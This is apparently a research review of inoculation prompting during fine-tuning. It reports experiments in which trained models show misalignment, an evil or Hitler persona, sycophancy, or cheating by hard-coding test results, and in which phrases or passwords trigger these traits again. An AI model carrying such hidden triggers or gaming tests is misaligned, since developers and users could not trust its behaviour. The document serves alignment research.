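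*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula as for hint reliance to measure how far an inoculation prompt accounts for an answer. Here the developer wants a high value on answers that show the unwanted trait, because it means that training on them has less left to teach the model.

If this explanation is right, only prompts that fit the trait should work. Tan and colleagues tested this on insecure code. A prompt describing a model whose code "often has a subtle error" reduced emergent misalignment, while a similar prompt that did not mention errors did not.

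They also changed what a prompt meant to the model without changing its wording. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob." and in capitals when told "You are Alice." They then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers. When used as the prompt in this training, "You are Bob." contained the habit of answering in Spanish about as well as a direct request for Spanish did. "You are Alice." contained the use of capitals less well than a direct request, so a learned association does not always suffice.

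Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on answers from an "evil" persona and scored the trained models from 0 to 100 for evil. The score was about 92 after ordinary training and about 32 after training with three prompts that asked for evil. Training with random sentences or neutral instructions as prompts left 97% and 95% of the trait in place. Before training, the prompts that asked for evil lowered the average loss on the evil answers from 3.70 to 3.36, while neutral prompts raised it to 3.83. The explanation predicts both results.

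### Or does the model tie the trait to the prompt?

The model might instead learn the trait in full and show it only when it sees the training prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalization. Any fixed text could have this effect, whatever its meaning, and the effect would apply to wanted traits as well as unwanted ones.

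Riché and Warncke trained models with irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about the planet Venus, and found that these suppressed some traits in five of seven set-ups. In the Spanish and capitals set-up, irrelevant prompts made the traits spread more. Each result comes from a single training run. They conclude that dependence on the prompt explains part of the effect in some experiments, but that when inoculation works well, it works mainly as intended.

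These results seem to conflict with Grant and colleagues' finding that irrelevant prompts barely help. One reason may be that they used the same system prompt in training and in their main tests, and put the extra prompts in the user's message. When they changed the system prompt for the test, most of the evil that remained after inoculation disappeared. The change also weakened the trait in several models trained with irrelevant prompts. How much a trait seems to spread therefore depends on everything that differs between training and testing, including text that the developer never meant as guidance.

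The four scores used to measure dependence can help distinguish the two explanations if they are computed from how often the unwanted trait appears instead of how often answers are correct. If the prompt only keeps the model from learning the trait, the trained model should show the trait about as often as the starting model when both are given the prompt (T1 ≈ B1). If the model has learned the trait and associated it with the prompt, T1 should be higher than B1.

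Africa and Holmes report the scores needed for this comparison. They fine-tuned three models on programming answers that cheat by hard-coding the expected test results. The cheating answers came after a prompt that asked for cheating, and the training data also included some honest answers after other prompts. The table shows how often each model cheated on new problems.

| Model | Starting model, with request | Ordinary training, no request | Inoculated, no request | Inoculated, with request |
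|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.5% | 96.3% | 4.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 96.9% | 98.5% | 5.3% | 80.1% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 40.1% | 87.1% | 5.7% | 80.9% |

Training raised the rate at which Qwen and OLMo cheated on request by 44 and 41 points, so both models had learned the trait and tied it to the request. Gemma cheated on request almost every time before training, and training did not raise its rate. These results suggest that a model learns whatever part of the trait the prompt does not already produce, and ties that part to the prompt. If so, both explanations are partly right, but three models are too few to be sure.

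There is also evidence that inoculation does more than make the trait depend on the prompt. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that, in the experiments with 6.9-billion-parameter models, some of the protection remained when the test included the inoculation prompt. If a model had fully learned the trait and showed it only when given the prompt, all of that protection would have disappeared.

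Another test is to reword the prompt many times during training, which should work as well as one fixed prompt if only the meaning matters. Riché and Warncke found that rewording usually restored the wanted trait but also brought back much of the unwanted one. When Grant and colleagues trained a model on sycophantic answers, the trait scored 94.1 without inoculation, 41.1 with three prompts in rotation and 5.6 on average with a single fixed prompt. Fixed wording therefore seems to account for part of the effect. However, some of the reworded prompts may have produced the trait less strongly. To control for this, an experiment could use fixed and varied prompts that make the trait equally likely before training.

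### How the trait comes back

A trait tied to a prompt can return when a user writes something similar. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." These prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

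In another experiment, the training data contained 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, among 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for answers in an unusual format. When the researchers asked for a name in that format, models trained without inoculation said they were Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". It failed in one, which they left out of the analysis. The other nine almost never said they were Hitler without the prompt, but nearly always did with it. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back.

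With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only in response to prompts with very similar wording, so the risk depends heavily on the choice of inoculation prompt. The risk is also hard to predict from one training run to the next. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought out the persona in up to 90% of answers from some models and none from others.

Training on the model's own answers reduces the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When they restored the prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of unrelated questions if another model had written the training answers, and to 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Adding written reasoning to the same training answers also lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate, from 6.3% to 3.1%.

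An unusual word in the prompt does not solve the problem by itself. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) put an invented token into several English system prompts. Negating the prompt or replacing the token with an English synonym often still produced misaligned behaviour, though the rate varied widely between training runs.

Inoculation can also confine wanted traits. Grant and colleagues wrote their evil answers in capitals, a harmless trait that the model should still learn. The model used capitals 99.4% of the time after ordinary training but only 54.8% after inoculation with three prompts. Inoculation with a single fixed prompt contained the evil trait almost completely but also blocked the use of capitals.

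### Adding clean examples under other prompts

The costs arise partly because every training example has the same prompt, so the model never practises good behaviour without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with stratified inoculation prompting. Clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one, make up 5% of the data. The method repeats them until they fill 25% of training and pairs them with varied prompts that do not ask for the unwanted trait. The other 75% is examples with both traits, all under the inoculation prompt. The clean examples serve the same purpose as unguided examples in ordinary guided training.

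The researchers tested this in six set-ups, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The unwanted trait appeared less often than after ordinary inoculation in every set-up, and the models kept more of the wanted trait on average. A control used the same examples, repeated equally often, but put the inoculation prompt before all of them. It did better than ordinary inoculation but worse than the stratified version, so changing the prompts helps beyond the effect of repetition. When 5% of the examples were clean, repeating them contained the trait about as well as using 25% or 50% distinct clean examples without repetition.

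The unwanted trait became much more common when examples that showed it were mistakenly put in the clean set, whereas putting clean examples under the inoculation prompt did little harm. A developer who is unsure about an example should therefore put it under the inoculation prompt.

Stratified models still show the trait when someone asks for it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced this by replacing up to half of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. The trait shown on request weakened roughly in proportion, so much of it remained. They also trained models to show the trait only when the request included a password, which a developer could delete from users' messages. Africa and Holmes later found that variants of the password could still trigger the trait.

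### Replacing the prompt with something users cannot type

An inoculation prompt also has to be able to produce the unwanted trait, which is impossible if the model refuses to show it or lacks the ability. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the prompt with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can train while the rest of the model stays fixed. Their method has three steps:

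1. Train an inoculation adapter on separate data that shows only the unwanted trait.
2. Freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the data that contains both traits.
3. Remove the inoculation adapter and use the model with the second adapter alone.

In one set-up, the researchers trained a model on dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. They wanted the model to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned. They trained the inoculation adapter on ordinary chat answers that another model had rewritten to be malicious. The adapter reduced misalignment more than an inoculation prompt did, and kept about as much of the model's tendency to answer in French.

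In another set-up, the unwanted trait was an ability that no prompt could produce. The training answers were in French encoded with a letter-shifting cipher, and the aim was for the model to learn French but not the cipher. An inoculation prompt did not stop the model from learning the cipher. With the adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although it had never seen unencoded French in training. The adapter contains no instruction, so this result supports Tan and colleagues' explanation. The method seems to work because something other than the weights being trained already produces the trait.

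Across nine set-ups, the basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting. It also left fewer and weaker unexpected triggers. Two variants with adjustable strength kept more of the wanted traits, but suppressed the unwanted ones less and left more triggers. The confidence intervals are wide, so the size of the improvement over prompting is uncertain. In Africa and Holmes's own test on sports advice, the adapter made the trait harder to trigger in two of three models but erased the wanted trait of adding historical background.

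Africa and Holmes instead replace the prompt with a new token. With the model frozen, they train the token on about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the trait. They then use it as the entire inoculation prompt and add clean examples, as in the stratified method. They delete the token before anyone uses the model, and nothing a user types can produce it.

In their main tests, an English request for the trait produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time after stratified inoculation, and at most 8% of the time after training with the token. Training with the token had little downside on Qwen and Gemma, but OLMo added historical background to only 15% to 49% of its answers, compared with about 50% under the stratified method. The trait was also still in the weights, and with access to them the researchers found prompts that partly restored it on Gemma and OLMo, though not on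 Qwen. A developer who releases a model's weights therefore cannot rely on the token's absence to contain the trait.

The token also failed to contain sycophancy and harassment. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* suggests that sycophancy is difficult partly because, when a user makes a false claim, the model has to withhold its agreement and also give the correct answer. Inoculated models rarely did both.

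### What this may mean for a model's character

Developers also use example conversations to train good conduct, such as honesty or restraint. If all the examples have the same system prompt, the model's good conduct may come to depend on that prompt in the same way. A prompt that describes the conduct could increase this dependence. By Tan and colleagues' explanation, if "You are an honest assistant" already makes honest answers likely, training on honest answers under that prompt would do less to make the model honest without it.

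This is an inference, because none of these researchers trained good conduct under a single system prompt and then tested the model without it. The closest evidence comes from an earlier experiment at Anthropic, described by Dubiński and colleagues. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

A direct test would be to train four copies of one model on the same examples of good conduct, one with a fixed descriptive prompt, one with a fixed neutral prompt, one with many varied prompts and one with no prompt. Each copy would then be tested with system prompts it had not seen in training. Until someone runs such a test, developers can vary the system prompt in this kind of training, leave it out of some examples, and check the model's conduct under unfamiliar and empty prompts before release.
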